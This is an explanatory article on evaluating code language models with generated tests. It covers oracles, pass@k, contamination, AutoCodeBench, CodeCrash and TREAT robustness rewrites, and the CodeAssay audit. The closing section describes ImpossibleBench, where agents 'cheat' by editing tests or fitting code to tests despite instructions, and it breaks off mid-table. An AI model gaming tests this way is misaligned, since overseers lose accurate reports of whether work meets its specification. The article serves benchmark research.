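# Testing the trustworthiness of code language models with generated data

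## What is measured, and why tests are generated

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A code language model is one that people use to write, complete, explain or repair programs. Early ones, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021, suggested the next few lines in a programmer's editor. Current ones also work as agents that search a codebase, edit files, run the tests and try again. Anyone who relies on such a model needs to know how often its code goes wrong and in what way. Most public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. People wrote or checked the best-known benchmarks by hand, but researchers now often generate the tasks, tests and attacks automatically, in many cases with another language model.

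### What trustworthiness includes

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that let a user rely on a code model: correctness, robustness, security, up-to-dateness, privacy, fairness and adherence to the specification. Correctness is the simplest of these. A model fails on correctness if, for example, it writes a median function that returns the wrong number whenever the list has an even length.

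A single program can fail on several properties at once. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on defects in generated code, includes a short Python program that registers new users on a website. The program is insecure because it pastes the visitor's name straight into a database command, so a visitor who types database code into the name field can change what the command does. The program is also out of date. It calls `append` on a table from pandas, a widely used data library, but version 2.0 of pandas removed that method, so the program crashes on any recent installation.

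Robustness is whether a model's answer stays the same after changes that should not affect it. In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models short programs and asked what each would output. They then renamed variables, inserted junk code or added false comments, none of which altered what the programs did. The models' performance fell by 14.1% on average.

Code can work without following its specification. For example, a program may run perfectly but import an outside library when the prompt forbids it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that models met all the constraints only 39% to 66% of the time on CIFE, a set of 1,000 tasks with explicit constraints.

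*Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds privacy and fairness to the list but measures neither. A model would fail on privacy if it filled in a configuration file with a real person's password, memorised from a public repository. It would fail on fairness if it was asked for a function that ranks job applicants and wrote one that deducts points for age, when the prompt never mentioned age.

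A good score on one property is weak evidence of good scores on the others. Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a set of tasks from real repositories.

### One test item, taken apart

A test item consists of a prompt and a rule for judging the response. Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and specifies that for a list of even length the median is the mean of the two middle values. The model under test responds with this:

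```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The oracle is whatever decides whether the response is correct. Here it is a test suite, a set of input and output checks for the task. Suppose the suite checks that `median([5])` returns 5, `median([3, 1, 2])` returns 2, and `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` returns 2.5. The response passes the first two checks but returns 3 on the last. Under the usual rule, a task earns no partial credit, so the score is zero.

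A person can work out three expected values in their head. For hundreds of checks, test authors usually write a reference solution, a program they take as correct, and record what it returns on every input. This saves a lot of labour, but the tests then depend on the reference solution being correct. If it contains the same slip as the response above, the suite lists 3 as the right answer for the last list, accepts the faulty program and rejects every correct one. A suite can also accept a faulty program because it is incomplete. Without the even-length check, the faulty response scores full marks.

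The standard measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. If 62 of 100 first attempts pass every check, pass@1 is 62%. Pass@1 is the simplest case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Evaluators estimate pass@k for a task by drawing n attempts, counting the c that pass, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. When k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, so running each task ten times and averaging the results gives a steadier estimate of pass@1 than running each task once.

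Much larger items have the same parts. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The prompt is the text of the report and the code before the fix, and the response is a change to that code. The oracle runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus tests that should pass both before and after. For other properties, the oracle may be an attack on the finished program, a lookup in a public package registry, or a person's judgment.

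### Why curated sets run short

A curated set is a collection of test items that people have written or checked one by one, and the first obstacle is the number of hours this takes. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to clean up SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company later had at least six engineers review each of 138 of those 500 problems, and still found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a function name or checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One model had often failed these 138 problems, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up about a sixth of the set. A security task takes even longer to prepare,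 since somebody also has to write a working attack.

Test sets also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. Kadam reports that by September 2026 the leading system scored 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified and the third-placed one scored 96.20%. With 500 tasks in the benchmark, that is a difference of four tasks, which is too few to tell which system is better.

A system that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems, which OpenAI's reviewers judged "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve. Lucky guesses at unmentioned names could explain some of these passes, but earlier exposure to the answers seems a likelier explanation for most of them. In one example from OpenAI, a task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project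 in question, had added that parameter around version 4.1.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement of it in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the prompts of HumanEval, a 2021 set of 164 Python problems on which nearly every developer then reported results, and found every prompt at least 43 times. They also paid experienced programmers to write new problems and kept 161, discarding about a third of the suggestions. Models that led on HumanEval did up to 43% worse on the new set.

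That drop overstates the effect of contamination, because the annotators had instructions to write problems that a strong model could not solve. A smaller experiment by the same team gives better evidence. When they added a popular training set of model-written exercises to one model's training, its HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on the new problems did not change. The exercises included many near-equivalents of HumanEval problems. Machine-generated data can therefore reproduce old test items, so even a newly generated test can be contaminated.

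The best recent measurement avoids the difficulty problem by keeping the tasks and disguising the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a translation layer between the agent and the project, so the agent sees the class `QuerySet`, for example, as `LedgerSuite`. The layer translates the agent's commands back before they run. Chen and colleagues also reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without fixing it. On SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three models and by 14.4 for a fourth, which they ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

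To check whether the disguised code was simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation only weakly, because a loss in the same proportion as on the older benchmark would have been just four or five tasks.

They also gave each model a task's description piece by piece, with no access to the code, and had experts look for details that the prompt had not supplied. The experts found such details on more than 65% of tasks. Some of these may be good guesses. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models named file paths correctly up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, and still up to 53% of the time on files from outside it. Models also recalled actual fixes or test contents on more than 18% of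 tasks, which is much harder to explain as guessing.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is shrinking. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies tasks that a closed model probably trained on. It gives the model the beginnings of code fragments that recur within one project but almost nowhere else, counts exact completions, and then checks whether the fix was already in the project's public code at the model's training cutoff. Removing these tasks lowered the top ten systems' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms. But the drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to models that generalise better.

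The two results can both be right. A newer model may no longer need to remember a particular fix but may still benefit from familiarity with Django. In the disguised projects, more than 80% of the agents' extra actions were for navigating the code, and fairly few were for editing or testing. The question is not settled, but developers have already changed what they report. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens its results for memorised problems and excludes them from its headline figures.

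### Rare languages and moving facts

Curated sets also tend to cover languages with plentiful public code. Four of the best-known benchmarks in Gao and colleagues' comparison (HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) contain only Python. Some cover more languages, such as FullStack Bench with 16 and AutoCodeBench, whose tasks were generated with language models, with 20. But rarely used languages have few public bug reports to collect and few people who can check an item.

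Some correct answers become wrong when a library changes, whatever the programming language. A test item written for an old version of pandas would mark the `append` call as correct, but that call now crashes. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) compared a group of libraries as they stood on 1 December 2023 with their latest releases, and collected 2,600 candidate functions, nearly all of them new or changed since that date. Someone would have to recheck a hand-made answer key at every release.

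### DataTrust, an early plan for generated tests

Generated data appeal to researchers because they make a scarce resource available on demand, a general point that Zhang, Hu and colleagues make in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026). Wang and colleagues had already applied the idea to code models in October 2024, when they proposed an auditing framework called DataTrust. For each property, software agents, rather than a human test author, would fetch relevant material, write prompts that probe for a failure, write an oracle for each prompt, run the model and inspect the results.

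In their example, an agent reads a library's documentation, finds a function that the maintainers have withdrawn, and writes a programming task for which that function used to be the natural choice. The oracle then only has to check whether the response calls the old function or its replacement. When the library changes again, the agents can repeat the process to keep the answer key current. DataTrust was also meant to trace each failure to the training data that caused it, such as old code that still used the withdrawn function.

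Wang and colleagues presented this vision paper in the new-ideas track at ICSE 2025, a software engineering conference. It described plans for a prototype and reported no experiments. No prototype named DataTrust seems to have followed, but parts of the plan have since appeared in separate projects. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) builds tests from release notes that postdate a model's training, and checks whether the model adopts the recommended replacement when given the new documentation. Tracing failures to training data has progressed more slowly. A paper by He and colleagues, including DataTrust's first author, identified 12 recurring links between faults in training data and faults in generated code, but found few studies that varied one feature of the data while holding the rest constant.

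Using a machine to write tests raises three questions: whether the oracle is correct, whether it is independent of the model under test, and whether the tests cover what matters. If a generator model writes a reference solution for the median function that mishandles lists of even length, thousands of automatic checks will repeat the mistake. If the same model, or a closely related one, writes both the reference solution and the response, the two may share a misunderstanding and agree on the wrong answer. Models also tend to score higher on tests they wrote themselves. Even if every test is correct, the set may leave out important behavior. A model could pass ten thousand tests about sorting and averaging lists and still write insecure code, such as code that pastes a visitor's name into a database command.

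## Generating programming tasks with executable answers

Correctness is the easiest property to test with generated data, because a computer can produce the expected answers by running a program. In August 2025 a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent released AutoCodeGen, a method in which language models supply the program, inputs and description that each task needs, and no person writes or edits a task. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the benchmark the team built with it.

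AutoCodeGen begins with a working program and writes the problem last, whereas a human author usually starts with the problem. Running the program gives the outputs directly, which avoids the mistakes language models often make when predicting outputs for difficult problems.

### How AutoCodeGen makes a task

The raw material is real code from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code from public GitHub repositories. Suppose the seed is a file from a small library's website that calculates the fee for an overdue book, records it in a log and prints a letter. The generator model, DeepSeek-V3, removes everything except the core logic and adjusts the difficulty, making trivial code harder and unwieldy code simpler. Here it might drop the log and the letter, then add a grace period and a maximum fee:

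```python
def late_fee(days):
    """Fee in cents for a book returned `days` days late."""
    if days <= 3:                # grace period
        return 0
    return min(20 * days, 500)   # maximum fee
```

Along with this solution, the model writes two sets of inputs but no outputs. The public set has up to three ordinary cases, which later serve as examples in the problem text. The private set has at least seven cases, including boundary cases and unusual values. In this example, the public inputs are 2 and 30, and the private inputs are -1, 0, 2, 3, 4, 10, 25 and 30.

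A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, then runs the function on every input. For the private set, the function returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 80, 200, 500 and 500. DeepSeek-V3 turns each input-output pair into a check, such as `assert late_fee(4) == 80`, which raises an error if the result is not 80. The sandbox then runs the solution against the finished checks to catch copying mistakes.

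Only then does DeepSeek-V3 write the problem text, with the solution and the tests in front of it. The text has to name the programming language, describe the task precisely, name every function and class that the tests use, define the inputs and outputs, include the public examples and avoid hints about the solution. Chou and colleagues added these rules because models often left out essential details, such as the name of the function to write. For the library fee, the result might be:

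> Write a Python function `late_fee(days)` that returns the fee, in whole cents, for a library book returned `days` days late. There is a grace period of three days. After that, the fee is 20 cents a day, up to a maximum of 500 cents. Examples: `late_fee(2)` returns 0, and `late_fee(30)` returns 500.

The new task now has to get through three filters:

- **Difficulty.** A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempts the problem ten times. If all ten attempts pass, the pipeline discards the problem as too easy. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.
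- **Quality.** DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, compares the tests with the problem text. It looks for mismatched names, random results, careless handling of decimal numbers and requirements that the text never mentions. Only problems without such faults survive.
- **Variety.** DeepSeek-V3 labels each remaining problem by category, and the pipeline draws from the categories in turn.

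AutoCodeGen generated tasks this way in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. Chou and colleagues had less seed code for 14 other languages, so they used a model to translate surplus problems along with their solutions and tests. They translated Python problems into Elixir or Ruby, for example, and JavaScript problems into PHP. The translated tasks then went through the same filters.

Tencent has also worked backwards to create larger tasks. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) starts from real code changes and business scenarios and turns each one into a short, colloquial request to a coding agent.

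### What running the solution guarantees

Running the solution guarantees that the expected outputs match what that program returns, but the program may not do what the problem text describes.

The library example has this fault. The problem text allows a fee of 20 cents for a book four days late, because only one day falls after the grace period, but the solution charges for all four days and returns 80. The public examples fit both readings, since a book two days late is free and a book 30 days late reaches the maximum under either one. A model that follows the first reading writes a reasonable program but scores zero, because the program fails the private checks for 4, 10 and 25 days.

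The sandbox cannot detect this, because the solution passes its own tests. The difficulty filter makes such faults more common in the finished set. It removes only problems that the weaker model solves in all ten attempts, so it discards many sound, easy problems but almost none whose tests contradict the text. The quality filter then has to find the faulty problems.

Scores at each stage fit this account. On a sample of 3,600 problems, Chou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.4% before filtering, 31.6% after the difficulty filter and 38.7% after the quality filter. To raise the score that much, the quality filter must have removed at least 18% of the remaining problems, and Gemini must have failed those more often than the ones that were kept. Many of the removed problems were presumably faulty, though some may have been sound problems that DeepSeek-R1 misjudged. A later version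 of the paper, *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the pipeline cannot fully ensure the quality of the problem texts or the completeness of the tests.

A second solution offers some protection. *AutoCode* (Zhou et al., 2026) generates competition problems with both a reference solution and a brute-force solution, a slow, simple program that tries every possibility. It filters out malformed problems by comparing the two programs' results on the test cases. For the library fee, a second program might add up the charges day by day and skip the first three days. It would then return 20 where the first returns 80, which would expose the ambiguity. But if both programs charge for the grace period, the comparison won't reveal the ambiguity. A model that writes both solutions is especially likely to interpret the problem the same way each time.

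### How many of the tasks are faulty

The resulting benchmark, AutoCodeBench, has 3,920 problems in 20 languages, with 184 to 200 problems in each. Each problem has an average of 9.6 test cases. In 1,622 of the problems, the model has to write several functions or classes.

Six professional annotators checked problems in the six languages that AutoCodeGen had used directly. They judged 87.6% of the problems valid, with error rates ranging from 6.7% in Shell to 16.5% in Python. The most common fault was an incomplete problem text. Some tests used a function or class name that the text never gave, and others required a particular error message that no reader could have guessed. OpenAI's reviewers found the same kinds of fault in SWE-bench Verified, which people had written and checked, so automation is not the only cause.

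The true error rate is probably higher than 12.4%. The annotators assumed that each problem text was correct and checked whether the tests matched it. They did not count missing boundary cases as errors. They also saw the reasoning and verdict on each problem from DeepSeek-R1, the same model that had passed these problems in the quality filter. The audit left out the 14 translated languages, which make up 71% of the benchmark and could contain further errors from translation.

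In the 2026 version, Chou and colleagues used another DeepSeek model to examine all 1,745 problems that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed. It attributed 538 of these failures, or 31%, at least partly to faulty problem texts or tests. Excluding those problems would raise Claude's score from 55.4% to 64.3%. This is a rough estimate, since the judging model may sometimes have classified a test as faulty when the program was wrong. The check covered only failures, so it could not find problems whose tests were too lenient.

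The project's successor, *AutoCodeBench-V2*, contains 1,000 problems that its developers refined using leading proprietary models and a sandbox. After they fixed several bugs in February 2026, the scores of all the tested models rose, so some earlier failures had come from the benchmark rather than from the models.

Generated tasks may also be less new than they appear. The seeds come from public code, which many of the tested models have probably seen in training. Tencent has also released about 37,000 training problems from the same pipeline, which any developer can use. When Chou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on them, its AutoCodeBench score rose from 22.5% to 28.9%. It improved by about as much on two human-made multilingual benchmarks, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one generator. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, fell slightly,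 from 18.3% to 17.7%.

### What the scores show

In the first version of the paper, Claude Opus 4 had the highest pass@1, at 52.4%. The 2026 version added Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 55.4%, and GPT-5, which scored 53.5%. These models are all from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores also measure single attempts, whereas an agent can run its code and try again. One Qwen model's score rose from 35.8% to 47.4% after three rounds of error messages from the sandbox.

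The highest score that a perfect model could reach is unknown. More than 40 models were tested, and 24.7% of the problems were solved by none of them. Presumably some of those problems are difficult and others are impossible. A shorter version, AutoCodeBench-Lite, includes only problems that at least two of the models solved. This removes problems with impossible tests, but also the hardest valid ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 69.9% on the shorter version.

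Comparisons between languages are even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 42.3% of the Python problems but 73.0% of those in Racket and 86.9% of those in Elixir, two much rarer languages. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty filter, which relied on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. That model is weak in rare languages, so it often failed problems that a strong model could easily solve, and these stayed in the set. The filter removed more of them in Python. The benchmark's "hard" label has the same limitation, because it means only that this weaker model failed all ten attempts.

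A fairer comparison uses the same tasks in every language. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, took the human-written contest problems in LiveCodeBench and asked models to solve each one in 12 languages. A program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, so the same tests work in any language and there is no need to translate them. One large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, took both benchmarks:

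| Language | AutoCodeBench | Multi-LCB |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 37.8% | 74.0% |
| C# | 71.9% | 66.5% |
| Kotlin | 58.0% | 67.7% |
| Ruby | 55.0% | 49.4% |
| Rust | 35.7% | 47.7% |

The model appears to be much better at C#, Kotlin and Ruby than at Python on AutoCodeBench, but it is worse at all three on Multi-LCB, where the problems are identical across languages. Contest problems differ from everyday programming, so Multi-LCB does not establish how well the model writes Ruby in practice. But the reversal supports the view that AutoCodeBench's language scores partly reflect which problems the filter kept.

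The filter cannot explain all the results. PHP was one of the translated languages, but Claude Opus 4.1 solved only 31.2% of the PHP problems, and all the models together solved 53.8%. The remaining PHP problems could be unusually difficult, or the translation could have damaged many of them. Finding out would require an audit of the PHP tasks.

Newer models still get low scores on some similar tests. On *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark in six languages, GPT-5.5 came first with a pass@1 of 43.5%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 43.3%. These scores are not directly comparable with those on AutoCodeBench, because the tasks are different.

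### Asking what a program returns

The problem text and the solution can't disagree if the program itself is the question. A test author can show a model the code for `late_fee` and ask what `late_fee(4)` returns, rather than asking the model to write the function. The answer is 80, even if the library meant to charge a different amount. A program with a bug is still a valid question because it returns a definite result. The author only has to exclude programs whose results vary, such as those that use random numbers or the current time, and specify the version of the language.

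CRUXEval established this format in January 2024. It has 800 short Python functions, each with an input and an output. A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote the functions and inputs, and running the code supplied the outputs. In output prediction, the model under test is given the function and the input and must predict the output. In input prediction, it is given the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output. Several inputs may be correct, as when 25 and 30 both give a late fee of 500, so the oracle runs the function on the proposed input and checks the result. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, got 81% of the outputs and 75% of the inputs right when it reasoned step by step.

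In 2025, Gao and colleagues disguised the programs in TREAT's output-prediction test, and models performed worse. This suggests that the models were relying partly on names and comments rather than following the code. Output prediction can reveal this kind of weakness, which a test of finished programs might miss.

Early versions of LiveCodeBench, a major benchmark, included code execution and test-output prediction, but its latest releases contain only code generation, as Ivanova and colleagues note. Output prediction measures how well a model reads code, but an agent with an interpreter can run the program instead. The format also doesn't measure whether a model can turn a vague request into a working program, which is where the generated tasks in AutoCodeBench most often go wrong.

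### CodeAssay and the value of an audit

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller benchmark of 185 Python tasks in ten categories, which the team wrote themselves. For each task, a team member who had not written it tried to find faults in the reference solution, looked for behavior that the tests required but the description omitted, and tried to write wrong programs that would pass the tests.

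Of the first 138 tasks, for which the team kept detailed records, 87 had at least one defect. In 59 tasks, the auditor found an incorrect program that passed every test. In 28, the tests required something that the description did not mention, as in the library example. In seven, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests, which AutoCodeGen would have caught by running the solution. The team dropped three tasks and repaired the rest.

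These figures do not show that people write worse tasks than AutoCodeGen does, because the CodeAssay auditor searched for weak tests, while Tencent's annotators were told to overlook missing boundary cases. A similar search of AutoCodeBench would probably find that far more than one in eight problems are faulty.

To see how much the defects mattered, Siddeeq and colleagues graded 1,890 existing model-written programs with the tests from before and after the audit. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate therefore barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models nearly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. Because errors can nearly cancel out in the average while hiding real differences between models, a benchmark with a plausible average can still be unreliable for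 choosing a model.

The team also used mutation testing to measure what the repaired tests could detect. A tool made 4,008 small changes to the reference solutions, and the team counted how many of the altered programs the tests rejected. In `late_fee`, one such change would replace `days <= 3` with `days < 3`, and the check for a book exactly three days late would catch it. CodeAssay's full test suites caught 82.6% of the changes, and the hidden tests used for grading caught 74.8%. Both figures are minimums because some of the surviving changes may not have affected what the program did. The full suites ran 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions but caught a smaller share of the changes, which shows that a test can run a line of code without checking that it works.

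Siddeeq and colleagues let each model see half of the tests and gave it one chance to repair a program that failed them. They then scored the resulting programs on the hidden half. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, solved 77.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved 98.9%. Repair fixed four of GPT-4o-mini's programs on the hidden tests but broke three others, possibly because the model had fitted its code to the tests it could see.

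CodeAssay can't be used to rank the top two models, because each has only two failures. Models fail more problems on AutoCodeBench, but an unknown share of those are problems that no correct program can pass. Scores also depend strongly on the choice of tasks, as shown by the difference between 98.9% on CodeAssay and 43.5% on DevBench.

The audit did not prevent errors elsewhere in the CodeAssay experiment. In an earlier run, the team had limited five of the models to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per response, and 36 responses contained code that could not run. Many of these were longer programs that the limit had cut off. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to get worse when its instructions stressed security, scoring 83.8%. After the team raised the limit, the model scored 91.4% with those instructions, the same as without them.

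## Altering existing tasks to test robustness and rule-following

Researchers have to check a newly generated task from scratch, but when they make a small change to a trusted task, they can rely on most of the checking already done. To test robustness, they rewrite a program without changing what it does and see whether the model's answer changes. To test rule-following, they alter a task's tests to contradict the written specification, so that a model can pass only by violating the specification.

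### Rewriting a program without changing its behavior

Output prediction suits such rewrites because the program itself settles the answer. Here is the library's fee function in disguise:

```python
def f(a):
    if not (a > 3):
        return 0
    if 1 > 2:
        a = a + 7
    return min(20 * a, 500)
```

This version returns 80 for a book four days late, just as the original does, but it has uninformative names, a roundabout condition and a branch of dead code, which never runs. A model that relied on the name `late_fee` instead of following the logic may give different answers for the two versions.

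*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on altered versions of 1,279 existing output-prediction questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. A script first strips the comments from each program and standardises its layout to create a baseline. It then renames everything, rewrites the conditions with 16 templates, or inserts junk code such as functions that are never called. A combined version applies all these changes at once.

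Three other versions leave the logic alone and add false text. For two of them, GPT-4o wrote general remarks that contradict the code. The script inserts these remarks as comments in one version and as printed messages in the other. For the third, GPT-4o wrote a plausible hint towards a specific wrong answer. In the fee function, such a hint might be a comment that a book four days late costs 20 cents because only one day counts. Lam and colleagues checked that the remarks and hints were false.

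Neutral rewrites and false hints test different weaknesses, because renaming a variable removes a clue while a false comment adds a misleading one. These questions are about what the code returns, which a comment cannot change. In ordinary projects, though, a programmer can reasonably trust a comment as evidence of what the code is for.

### The relative drop

Researchers usually report the result as a relative drop:

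relative drop = (score on originals − score on rewrites) / score on originals × 100%

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly, but only 60 of the rewritten ones. Its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, a relative drop of 20/80, or 25%. A weaker model that goes from 40 to 30 loses 10 points but has the same relative drop.

The relative drop also hides some of the instability. The model that went from 80 to 60 correct answers might have lost 28 and gained 8, in which case the rewrite changed the result on 36 questions even though the total fell by only 20.

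When 17 models in CodeCrash answered without writing out any reasoning, the combined structural rewrite lowered their scores by an average of 14.0 percentage points. General false comments lowered scores by 13.5 points, false printed messages by 13.3 and specific false hints by 11.1. Among the separate structural changes, junk code lowered scores the most, by 6.5 points, and rewritten conditions the least, by 1.6.

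Renaming lowered scores by 8.2 points on the LiveCodeBench questions but only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where every function is already named `f`. The larger drop could mean that models rely on meaningful names instead of following the code, or that they remembered the LiveCodeBench programs, which came from solutions people had submitted to the practice site LeetCode. Chen and colleagues used renaming to disguise whole projects and measure contamination. Renaming can therefore reveal either problem, but a drop in scores does not show which one caused it.

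Reasoning step by step helps considerably. Under the combined structural rewrite, GPT-4o's relative drop was 19.7% when it answered directly and 4.9% when it reasoned first. Telling a model to ignore the comments helped much only when the model also reasoned. On the LiveCodeBench questions with false comments, this instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 39.7% to 41.8% when it answered directly, and from 70.2% to 82.1% when it reasoned.

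More reasoning did not protect every model. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, answered all the original LiveCodeBench questions correctly but lost 28.4 points when the programs contained false hints. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point on the same questions, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, lost about one point. On four questions, however, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens, alternating between its own correct answer and the hint.

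### What the 14.1% in TREAT consists of

For TREAT, Gao and colleagues applied the CodeCrash alterations to programs from two coding-practice sites, GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. TREAT covers 26 models in all, but the average decline of 14.1% comes from the 16 models in its robustness table. It also combines neutral rewrites with false text, and models that reason with models that answer directly. Separate averages for these groups look very different:

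| Alteration | Relative drop, 7 reasoning models | Relative drop, 9 models answering directly | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined structural rewrite | 2.6% | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| False comments | 7.4% | 22.7% | 16.0% |
| False printed messages | 3.5% | 26.6% | 16.5% |
| False hints | 4.9% | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Average | 4.6% | 21.5% | 14.1% |

The headline figure therefore mostly reflects models that answered without reasoning. Gao and colleagues conclude that all the models degrade substantially, but GPT-5 had an average drop of zero and Gemini 2.5 Pro a drop of 1.0%. However, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-A22B lost only 2.5% under the structural rewrite but 27.6% when the programs contained false comments.

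These models all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 scored 99.5% on the original programs and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100%, so questions this short can no longer separate the best models. Larger programs, such as the disguised projects that Chen and colleagues built, leave more room for scores to differ, although contamination explains some of the drop in scores on those projects.

### Checking that a rewrite is valid

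No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically on all inputs. Output prediction avoids this problem because each question concerns a single input. Lam and colleagues ran every rewritten program on the inputs in the question to confirm that it still worked correctly.

This check can catch, for example, a faulty template that turns `days <= 3` into `not (days >= 3)`. The two conditions differ only when a book is exactly three days late. The fee is then 60 cents instead of zero. If the question is about three days and the oracle's answer is still 0, a model that correctly reads the rewritten code answers 60 and gets no credit. The mistake does no harm in a question about 30 days, because both versions return 500.

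Invalid rewrites of this kind make models look less robust than they are. If 5 of 100 rewrites change the answer but the oracle keeps the original answers, a model that traces every program perfectly scores 100% on the originals and 95% on the rewrites. The faulty test causes the entire 5-point drop. A model that remembers the original answers and ignores the code would show no drop.

Checking a rewritten program on one input is not enough when the model has to translate or repair it, because the program's whole behavior then matters. Evaluators need either transformations that always preserve behavior, such as consistent renaming, or a test suite that covers the cases a rewrite might change. Any fault in an original question also carries over to its altered versions. CodeCrash has seven altered versions of each program, so a fault in one original affects eight questions.

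Running the code does not show whether false text has the intended effect. In CodeCrash's input-prediction questions, general false comments raised scores by a relative 4.2% on average. These questions can have many correct inputs, and the comments sometimes pointed to an easy one. For example, a false comment that `late_fee` always returns 0 might lead a model to guess an input of 1, for which the function does return 0. Lam and colleagues treat these gains as a side effect of the format rather than a sign of robustness.

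### Consistency checks without a reference answer

An evaluator can use a rewrite to detect a model's error even without knowing the right answer. If a model predicts 80 for the fee function and 20 for its renamed copy, at least one prediction is wrong. Consistency checks extend this idea to tasks that have no reference solution.

In a round-trip check, a model describes a program in words, then writes the program again in a new session that contains only the description. The evaluator runs both versions on the same inputs. Suppose the description of a late-fee program is "20 cents a day after a three-day grace period, up to 500 cents". For a book four days late, the new program might return 20 where the original returns 80. The mismatch shows that information was lost, but not whether the description was too vague or the model misread it.

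If the description repeats the code line by line, the regenerated program also matches the original, even when the model cannot identify the program's purpose. The evaluator therefore has to limit how closely the description may follow the code.

Another check compares several solutions to the same problem. If four programs return 80 for `late_fee(4)` and a fifth returns 20, a person knows to examine that input, and the majority answer can serve provisionally as the expected output. AutoCode similarly compares a reference solution with a brute-force solution.

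Consistent answers can still be wrong. If the library meant to charge only for the days after the grace period, a perfect round trip still reproduces a faulty program. A model that answered every problem with a function returning 0 would be perfectly consistent but useless.

Agreement between solutions is good evidence that they are correct only if their errors are independent. If a model misreads one problem in ten and its attempts are independent, three attempts will all be wrong on only one problem in a thousand. But if an ambiguous sentence causes the misreading, the model may make the same mistake every time, producing three matching wrong solutions on one problem in ten. Repeated attempts by one model at the same text are probably closer to this second case. So when a problem has a single right answer, disagreement proves that at least one solution is wrong, but agreement is much weaker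 evidence that they are all right.

### ImpossibleBench

In the robustness tests, the program is correct and the added text is misleading. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) instead alters tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified by keeping the written specification and making each task's tests wrong, in one of two ways.

Suppose the specification sets no fee for a book returned two days late, and one test checks that `late_fee(2)` returns 0. A one-off mutation changes the expected value in that test to 40. A conflicting mutation keeps the correct test and adds a copy that expects 40, so the same call would have to return two different values to pass both. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the mutations. The idea comes from mutation testing, which changes the program instead of the tests.

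Zhong and colleagues told the agents to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. The agents could still read and edit the test files, as programmers usually can. They could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests. The cheating rate is the share of altered tasks that an agent passes, and the ideal score is zero. Agents passed by changing the tests or by fitting their code to the tests rather than the specification.

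GPT-5 had very different rates on the four task sets:

| Task set | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
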